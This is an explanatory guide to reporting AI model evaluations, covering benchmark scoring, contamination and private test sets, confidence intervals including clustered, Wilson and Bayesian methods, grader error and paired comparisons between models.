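# How to report AI model evaluations: error bars, private test sets and documentation of the setup

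## What an evaluation score is and what a report has to establish

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI system under a fixed procedure, with rules for scoring the answers. A benchmark is an evaluation that many parties reuse to compare systems. Most systems tested are language models, which are programs that learn to produce text and computer code from a very large collection of examples, called training data. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult them when choosing a product, and governments run their own tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

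*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), uses "evaluation" to mean one set of tests. Other writers often call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

### From one item to a percentage

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Suppose an item in a school mathematics test reads: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The evaluator's software puts the question into a prompt, which is the text the model receives, perhaps with an instruction to end with a number. The model produces an output, say two lines of working that end with 26. A grader then decides whether the output is correct. Here the grader can be a short program that compares the last number in the output with an answer key. The item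 scores 1 because the numbers match, and would score 0 otherwise.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, to explain what a benchmark consists of. The task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is exact matching against the answer key. Together they stand in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which can't be observed directly. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Exact matching is easy to run and always gives the same answer the same score, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. For example, a model that answers "twenty-six" may get 0 if the key has "26".

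When many different answers could be right, evaluators have another model grade the answers using a written marking scheme, or they ask people to grade them. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, model graders can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts can change between runs and need checking against human judgement, while human graders are slow and expensive.

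The headline percentage is the average of the item scores. A model that gets 400 of 500 items right scores 80%. Each attempt at an item is a trial, and one trial per item may not be enough, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, lists other sources of variation, including the hardware and the environment in which the system works. If a model answers an item correctly in three of four trials, evaluators can score that item 0.75 and average over the items as before.

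That average can measure how well the system does on these particular 500 items, or it can estimate how well the system would do on the much larger population of similar questions from which the 500 are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction. Someone choosing a model for real work normally wants the estimate for the larger population.

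### The system behind the score

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug in a software project, it needs other software that lets it open files, run commands, remember earlier steps and try again. This software is called a scaffold (Anthropic's guide also calls it an agent harness). An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to work through a task in many steps, so an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

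In an evaluation report, the base model is the model that the rest of the tested system is built on, and the report should identify it by exact version. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model that has completed only its first stage of training, before its developer has taught it to follow instructions, so a report that uses the term should define it.

Grading an agent is more complicated than checking a number. In SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, the agent works on real problem reports from popular Python projects, and the grader runs each project's own tests. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. These graders can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item that was scored as a failure because its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, and so a better solution for the customer than the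 item allowed for.

Benchmark authors often publish their items, which lets anyone repeat the test. But model developers gather much of their training data from the web, so the published items can end up in it. Contamination is the exposure of a system to test items, their answers or close equivalents before or during the test. Exposure during the test can happen when an agent with internet access finds the answer key while it works. The usual defence is a private test set, whose items the owner withholds from publication and from model developers and uses only for scoring. NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it tests models on "blind" datasets in a closed environment to keep the test data out of training.

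### Three questions about one claim

Suppose a company claims in a product announcement that Model A scores 80% and Model B 76% on a 500-question benchmark. A reader who wants to act on this claim needs answers to three questions.

1. Could chance explain the difference?
2. Had either model seen the questions?
3. What exactly did the evaluator run?

A gap between two scores may be due to chance. Model A answered 400 of 500 questions correctly, and Model B answered 380. If A had missed ten more and B ten fewer, they would have tied. Chance affects both which questions are chosen and how the model answers them, which gives each score a margin of error of between 3.5 and 4 points in either direction. A customer who pays more for A because it scored four points higher may therefore not be getting a better model. A developer deciding whether to release B as the new version of A faces the same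 uncertainty. If the latest round of training did real damage, the developer would hold back the release, but if the four-point drop is noise, the developer would go ahead.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a fictional example in which accounting for uncertainty reverses the choice between two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", for a job that involves coding and mathematics. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's lead on the third, so it looks like the better choice. But once Miller calculates the uncertainty of each difference, only Galleon's lead of 2.5 points on a 5,000-question mathematics test can be distinguished from noise.

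**Exposure.** More questions would reduce the random error in a score, but they would not fix contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. Telling the two cases apart is even harder with models, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

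Leakage of only some of the test questions can produce a gap of four points. Suppose that A and B both have a true success rate of 76% on unfamiliar questions, but that 83 of the 500 test questions were in A's training data and A gets all of those right. If A also gets about 317 of the other 417 right, its total is 400, or 80%. The customer's own work was presumably not in the training data, so A would do no better than B on that work.

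Governments have the same worry when they test for danger. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, developed with NIST's AI centre. The best models got roughly 67% right. Scale's head of policy told the news site FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that it was key to use questions no model had seen before and to hold the data back. If the questions had leaked, a model could appear to know more about dangerous chemistry than it does, and officials might restrict it unnecessarily.

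**Set-up.** Angulo and colleagues say a score depends on at least five things: the system, the software that runs the test, elicitation, the sample of questions, and contamination. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, settings, tools or training so that a model shows the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators usually publish only the model's name and the score. Of the published evaluation documents that Angulo and colleagues audited, only 13% reported how much elicitation the evaluators had done.

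The method of counting attempts can by itself change a score greatly. An agent that completes a task in 75% of its trials has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care about the first figure, while an airline that puts the agent in front of customers needs the second. If system A's 80% counts any success in three attempts and system B's 76% comes from a single attempt, B is very probably the stronger system.

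A buyer needs to know the set-up to tell whether customers can get the advertised performance. A's developer may have used a scaffold that customers do not get, or a setting that lets the model reason for longer and costs more. NAAIMES notes that different hosting companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different abilities, for instance because one of them has compressed it to save money. A developer that uses a test to clear a model for release also needs to know that it tested the version it is about to ship.

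These are practical matters for large institutions. NIST, for example, has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI.

### When the score is too low

In marketing, the error to watch for is a score that is too high. In safety testing, a score that is too low is also a risk, because the evaluator often wants to know whether a model is *unable* to do something, and underestimating its ability gives false reassurance.

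Suppose the 500 questions test knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 80%. Model B scores 76%, so the developer releases it without them. But B may have refused 20 questions that it could have answered correctly, which would account for the whole shortfall. A user who finds a wording that B does not refuse would then have a model that meets the 80% threshold, without the safeguards. A confusing prompt or a badly configured copy of the model could also make the score understate what B can do. NAAIMES lists refusals, misread instructions and degraded copies among the faults that evaluators should look for, and several of these faults are hard to detect from the average score.

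A very low score is especially suspect. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails an item in every one of many trials, the item is usually broken. One audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, found that an item could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checked a particular location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

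Which kind of error is worse, and how the test should be run, depend on what the score is for. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says members of the international network agree that evaluators may need to test either best-case performance or performance under expected use, depending on their objective. A buyer will mostly want to know about performance under expected use, but someone who has to rule out a danger needs to test something close to the best case, because a determined misuser will keep trying. A single company can have an interest in both kinds of error, since a high score on the coding test helps its sales and a low score on the weapons test helps it avoid restrictions.

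### How the bare top score became normal

Other experimental sciences commonly print the standard error, a measure of how far chance may have moved a result, in parentheses beside or beneath the result. Machine learning instead has what Miller describes as a "highest number is best" mentality, in which papers set the top result in bold and need not test whether chance could explain its lead.

Several surveys have found that many papers leave out significance tests or estimates of uncertainty. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. The share that tested differences for statistical significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, 174 had a section on experiments but only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval", according to *A Boo(n) for Evaluating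 Architecture Performance* (2018). Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed 121 NeurIPS 2017 papers that proposed new prediction methods. Of these, 32% reported confidence intervals, none explained how the intervals were calculated, and 3% formally compared the new method with its rivals. Bean and colleagues found an uncertainty estimate or statistical test for 16.0% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed, which were published between 2018 and 2024. These surveys cover different kinds of paper and count different things, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend over time.

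Convenience is probably part of the explanation. In 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% of the translation papers compared their own scores with numbers copied from earlier papers, which saves running the rival system. Marie and colleagues show what can go wrong. They scored one system's Japanese-to-English translations with BLEU, the field's standard measure of overlap with a human translation, and got 25.5. When they split the text into words and punctuation marks in a different but common way before scoring, the same translations got 27.8. That 2.3-point difference is larger than the 1.1 points that separated the top two systems in the competition the translations came from.

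There were exceptions by 2024. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, had made confidence intervals familiar, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included simple ones. The main bodies now writing guidance are NIST and the ten-member NAAIMES. NIST's AI centre (CAISSI, until recently CAISI) sought comments on drafts of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in November. NAAIMES completed its first best-practice document in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

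## Putting an error bar on a single score

Before calculating an error bar, an evaluator has to decide whether the score is meant to describe performance on the benchmark's own items or on the wider population of items they represent. NIST's report on statistical models (AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The best estimate may be the same for both, say 80%, but the error bars differ.

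Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets 80 of them right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because a second run would produce the same 80 correct answers. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, since another 100 questions of the same kind might include more that the model can't answer. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88%. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.)

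NIST tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. For some pairs of models, chance could not plausibly explain the difference in benchmark accuracy but could explain the difference in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a developer could correctly say that one model does better on GPQA-Diamond, but would not have good evidence that it does better on hard science questions in general.

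NIST lets evaluators choose the target but asks them to state it explicitly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two examples in which benchmark accuracy is the right target because people care about the particular questions: a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, and a list of important open problems.

### The usual formulas

Miller's formulas are for generalized accuracy, and they treat the *n* items as independent random draws from a very large population of questions. If sᵢ is the score on item *i* and s̄ is the average score, the standard error is

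SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When every item scores either 0 or 1, this is almost exactly

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval is

s̄ ± 1.96 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

For a model that gets 400 of 500 items right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the interval's width would take 2,000 items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

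The right-or-wrong formula doesn't suit items that give partial credit. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used it for such scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide. Miller also recommends reporting the number of items with the score and its standard error.

### Items that come in groups

These formulas can be badly wrong when questions are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give an evaluator less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

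Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* from the same group, or cluster. A pair adds to the total if the model scored above its average on both items or below it on both. If scores within a group are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out. At the other extreme, suppose 100 items come in ten groups of ten, and a model scoring 50% gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. The ordinary standard error is 5 points, but the clustered one is 15.8 points, the same as for ten independent items.

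Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The increase on DROP means that its 9,622 questions gave roughly as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator ignores the groups. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, and scored a small mathematics model on them. When the problems came from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about equally wide, so its coverage (how often it contained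 the true value) fell from 99% to 51%.

A textbook formula explains most of this. With *m* items per group, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The correlation between items in the same group, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the GSM-Symbolic templates. With ten variants per template, the standard error should therefore be √7.66, or 2.77, times as large. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured.

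Clustering corrections need a fair number of groups. Qiu tried one that resamples whole groups, and its intervals covered the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. With 40 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two software projects and zero when they came from one, because results from a single project contain no information about how much projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results, such as other systems' public scores on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised coverage to 94–95% on SWE-bench, but coverage was as low as 76% for scores that count any success in 16 attempts as a pass.

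Groups of items count as clusters in this sense only if they would be different in another version of the test, as passages, templates and software projects would be. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, sorts its items by subject and difficulty. If every version of the test has the same mix of subjects and levels, these categories add no uncertainty, even though Qiu found that the formula fits well if one treats them as groups. With the mix fixed in this way, the ordinary interval covered the true value 99% of the time.

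### What repeated trials buy

Even with independent items, uncertainty in a score has two parts. One comes from the choice of items, which differ in difficulty, and the other from the randomness of the model's answers. With *K* trials per item, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score is

variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

Running more trials per item reduces only the variance within items. Suppose the model's chance of success varies evenly across items, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. Then the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. A second trial cuts the total variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

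The table applies this to a benchmark with 500 items. It gives the margin on either side of the score, in percentage points, for a 95% interval.

| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Every trial counted as a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows an easy mistake. Six trials on each of 500 items produce 3,000 results, but putting *n* = 3,000 into the standard-error formula gives a margin of 1.8 points, when the correct margin for generalized accuracy is 2.9. The six trials of one item are a cluster, because they share its difficulty. The correct method is to average the trials for each item and then apply the formula to the 500 averages. A test with 3,000 different items would have the 1.8-point margin, so adding new items is better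 than repeating trials if the items are available and cost no more.

For benchmark accuracy, only the randomness within items counts. If pᵢ is the share of trials in which the model got item *i* right, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (K − 1) ) / n

An evaluator needs at least two trials per item to separate the two kinds of variation. With only one, the usual formula gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST also found.

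On some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can eliminate the randomness within items. If the model answers without first writing out any reasoning, and the evaluator can see the probability it gives each option, the probability of the correct option can serve as the item's score. Under the same assumption about difficulty, this reduces the variance as much as unlimited trials of each item would.

Miller advises against changing a model's temperature just to reduce noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. On a true-or-false test where the chance of a right answer again varies evenly from 0% to 100% across items, a model at temperature zero always gets an item right if the chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. The variance within items disappears, but the variance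 between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single trial stays the same, and extra trials no longer help.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly run from a third to 100%, the average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise in comparisons between models came from the randomness of the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total noise stayed similar.

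### Why scores change from run to run

Scores on small mathematics benchmarks can vary widely between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on several tests, including AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The top of that range looks too high, because the standard deviation of a single run's score can't be much above 9 points if 30 items vary independently. The larger figures may describe the whole spread of scores. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points on AIME'24 for evaluations with eight attempts per problem. One more correct answer on AIME'24 still raises a single run's score by 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested recent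 methods for improving one small model's reasoning, the gains on AIME'24 fell within the original model's variation between runs.

They recommend averaging at least ten runs. That makes the average much more repeatable, but 30 problems is still a small sample. With difficulty spread evenly as before, the margin for generalized accuracy on 30 items is still about 11 points after ten runs, and more runs would not bring it below about 10.

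Some papers use the spread between runs as their only error bar. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), for example, repeats each evaluation eight times, finds standard deviations below 5 points on the AIME tests and below 2 on GPQA, and concludes that its results are statistically reliable. These figures show that the scores are repeatable on the same items, but they do not measure how the scores would change with other items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, also reports small differences between runs (under half a point), but it warns readers not to use them to judge whether two models differ. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench on the same grounds.

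Even for benchmark accuracy, the spread of overall scores from a few runs is a poor measure of run-to-run variation. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-item test and compared this method with one that calculates the variation within each item and then averages it across items. Both methods give the right answer on average, but the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the other.

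Results often vary from run to run even at a temperature of zero, which should remove that variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI systems that build websites, a model attempted 980 coding tasks twice at temperature zero, and 113 of them (11.5%) changed between pass and fail.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. A model that reasons at length then continues from a different word and may reach a different answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 hardware configurations, which differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of questions processed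 together. With a common 16-bit number format (BF16), the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9 points on AIME'24 and about 1 point on the 500-item MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was zero.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, gives a reason why the order of addition can change between two runs on the same machine. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier.

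Someone who tests a model through a company's online service usually can't control any of this. Yuan and colleagues recommend using a temperature above zero, running the test several times, and reporting the average with error bars. They suggest 32-bit precision for anyone who insists on a single run at temperature zero. (Which serving settings to record is a matter for the documentation of the set-up.)

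### When there are few items

Bell-curve formulas need a large enough sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these formulas are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They add that such benchmarks are increasingly common because expert-written questions are expensive.

They tested this by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. When the simulated items came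 in groups, even intervals based on the clustered standard error were too narrow.

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval fails most obviously when a score is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 27 of 30 items right, the formula gives an interval of 79% to 101%. If it gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to answer every similar question correctly.

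The Wilson score interval avoids both problems. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *z* is 1.96, it is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method calculates the standard error that each possible true accuracy would imply, and keeps the accuracies that are compatible with the observed score. Its interval isn't centred on that score and can't go below 0% or above 100%.

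Bowyer and colleagues also discuss a simple Bayesian interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *S* correct answers out of *n*, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

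| Method | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 79% to 101% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74% to 97% | 89% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73% to 98% | 88% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely at the start | 74% to 96% | 89% to 100% |

All of these take a line or two of code. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(27, 30).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the Wilson interval, and `beta(28, 4).interval(0.95)` gives the Bayesian one.

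At 100 items, the usual formula's loss of coverage is modest on average, and the authors accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of items. They decline to name an exact cut-off, while Wang accepts the central limit theorem above about 100 items. For 400 correct out of 500, Wilson's interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, within about 0.2 points of the usual one at each end. But Wilson's interval takes no extra work, so there is little reason to use anything else for right-or-wrong items with one trial each. The choice of interval matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, which are common in safety tests. If a model fails all 30 items in a test of a dangerous ability, the Wilson interval still reaches 11%.

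The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes before seeing any data. When Bowyer and colleagues reran them with other distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual formula, and often better.

Wilson's formula doesn't handle groups or repeated trials. For grouped items, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall accuracy. The computer draws thousands of possible combinations of overall accuracy and scatter, weights each by how well it predicts the observed results, and computes the interval from the weighted combinations. This was the only method they found reliable for small grouped benchmarks.

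### Mixed models

NIST recommends that evaluators consider a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which other sciences have used for a long time. In its simplest form, *p* is the chance that a given AI model answers a given item correctly, and

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the item

An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. The analyst treats the item difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and uses all the results to estimate the curve's spread and the models' abilities together. Averaging a model's chance of success over the curve gives the model's generalized accuracy.

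On GPQA-Diamond, NIST's mixed model gave similar scores to the simpler methods but narrower intervals than the plain average or an average over repeated trials.

It also estimates each item's difficulty, which can help find faulty items. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The method can also separate variation between items from variation between repeated trials of the same item. The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they tended to be consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. The pattern was reversed on the logic questions, so repeated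 trials would help more there.

The extra precision depends on more assumptions. In the simple version, difficulties follow a bell curve, items are independent after accounting for difficulty, and a single number describes each AI model's ability. A benchmark with many easy items and a few nearly impossible ones would not fit the bell curve well. NIST says that mixed models offer some ways to check these assumptions, and that its findings hold when the statistical model is well specified.

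The choice of statistical method can make a result look much more certain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers. In one comparison of how often reviewers' points were correct, a simple analysis of averages for each paper gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, while a mixed model fitted to the individual points gave a p-value below 0.001. The authors attribute the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power. They may be right, but when a conclusion depends on the method, readers should see both results.

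Related models can reduce the number of repeated trials needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a model that combines information across tasks. With five trials per task, it closely matched 80-trial estimates of the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. Sparse data are a harder problem. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted mixed models to results from 22 agent benchmarks, but their main dataset had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. They note that statistical assumptions can produce an estimate where the data barely support one, but can't replace the missing comparisons.

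### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals measure the effect of chance under one fixed procedure. Seryakov, a former particle physicist, points out in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* that experiments also have systematic errors, which come from the design and push the result in one direction. For instance, the benchmark's questions may differ from the work a customer has in mind, or a different prompt might give a different score. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could change which model scored better, and that adding more similar tasks, however many, would barely improve the ranking of the underlying models.

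When another model does the grading, grader error is probably the most important source of error that a standard error bar leaves out. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals don't account for the choice of grader and prompt, and that their coverage gets worse as the amount of data grows.

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, and the system's true score is 60%. On average, the measured score will be 62.8%. With 500 items, the 95% interval around that figure is 58.6% to 67.0%, which includes the true score. With 10,000 items, the interval narrows to 61.9% to 63.7% and no longer includes the true score, because adding items doesn't correct the grader's errors.

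The way to find out is to compare the grader with people:

1. Take a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted and another of those that it rejected, say 200 of each.
2. Ask people who know the subject to mark them using the same marking scheme, without seeing the grader's verdicts. At least some answers should go to two people, because if people often disagree with each other, the marking scheme itself may be unclear.
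3. Work out what share of each sample the people marked as correct.
4. Multiply the share of all answers that the grader accepted by the share of the accepted sample that was correct. Do the same for the rejected answers, and add the two results.

In the example with 10,000 items, people might find that 187 of the 200 accepted answers and 6 of the 200 rejected ones were correct. The corrected score is 0.628 × 0.935 + 0.372 × 0.03, or 59.8%. Its margin is about 2.5 points, which gives an interval of 57% to 62%. This interval is much wider than the original, mostly because the human samples are small, but it contains the true score. To narrow it, the evaluator should have people mark more answers, since adding test items would hardly help.

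A single agreement rate can be misleading. The grader in this example agrees with people on about 95% of answers but still raises the score by nearly 3 points. A grader that accepted every answer would agree with people 90% of the time on a system that was right 90% of the time. Evaluators should also repeat the check for each system they test, because a grader may be more lenient towards one system's style of answer than another's. They should repeat it again whenever they change the grading model or its instructions.

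## Comparing models and deciding how many questions to ask

Many readers compare two scores by checking whether their error bars overlap. In the earlier example, Model A scored 80% (95% confidence interval 76.5% to 83.5%) and Model B scored 76% (72.3% to 79.7%) on the same 500 items. The intervals overlap, so it looks as if chance could explain A's lead.

Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the models answer different questions. It allows for chance raising one score and lowering the other, each by about as much as is plausible, and both rarely happen at once. If each model answered a separate set of 500 questions, a gap of 5.1 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. The intervals would still overlap until the gap reached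 7.3 points.

The bigger problem is that A and B answered the same questions. If the 500 items happened to be harder than usual, both scores fell together and the gap between them hardly changed. Wang gives the example of two students, one who gets 60% on last year's exam and another who gets 50% on this year's. Last year's exam may have been easier, but that can't explain the difference if both students took the same exam.

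### Pairing the answers

In a paired analysis, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and then works only with the differences. If dᵢ is A's score minus B's on item *i*, and d̄ is the average difference, Miller gives the standard error as

paired SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

This is the formula for a single score, applied to differences. With one trial per right-or-wrong item, the evaluator needs only two counts: *b*, the number of items that A alone got right, and *c*, the number that B alone got right. Then, almost exactly,

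paired SE = √( ( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / n )

Suppose that on a 500-question test, models A and B are both right on 355 questions and both wrong on 75, while only A is right on 45 and only B is right on 25. The paired standard error is √((0.14 − 0.0016)/500), or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for A's 4-point lead is 0.7 to 7.3 points. Treating the scores as independent gives −1.1 to 9.1 points, which includes zero. The extra precision requires only keeping the results for each question.

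McNemar's test gives a similar answer without relying on a bell curve. It ignores the 430 items where both models scored the same and treats the other 70 as coin tosses. If A and B were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would occur about 2.2% of the time.

Someone who has both standard errors and the correlation between the models' item scores can get the paired figure from another of Miller's formulas:

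paired SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

Published reports rarely give the correlation. Wang, who measured more than 100,000 pairs of models, offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example these are 1.7 and 1.8 points. The rule is exact when the two scores are equally precise and have a correlation of 0.5, but it can greatly overstate the error for closely related models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in a top ten on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with about 12,000 questions. At 0.99, the rule gives a standard error seven times too large.

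Miller recommends printing the paired results next to the main scores. With a third model, C, which scored 79%, the table might look like this (differences and standard errors are in percentage points):

| Comparison | Difference | Paired standard error | 95% interval | Correlation | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +4.0 | 1.7 | +0.7 to +7.3 | 0.60 | 500 |
| A − C | +1.0 | 1.5 | −1.9 to +3.9 | 0.66 | 500 |
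| C − B | +3.0 | 1.6 | −0.1 to +6.1 | 0.63 | 500 |

If each model had several trials per item, the evaluator averages each model's scores on that item before subtracting. If the items come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences just as it does to single scores.

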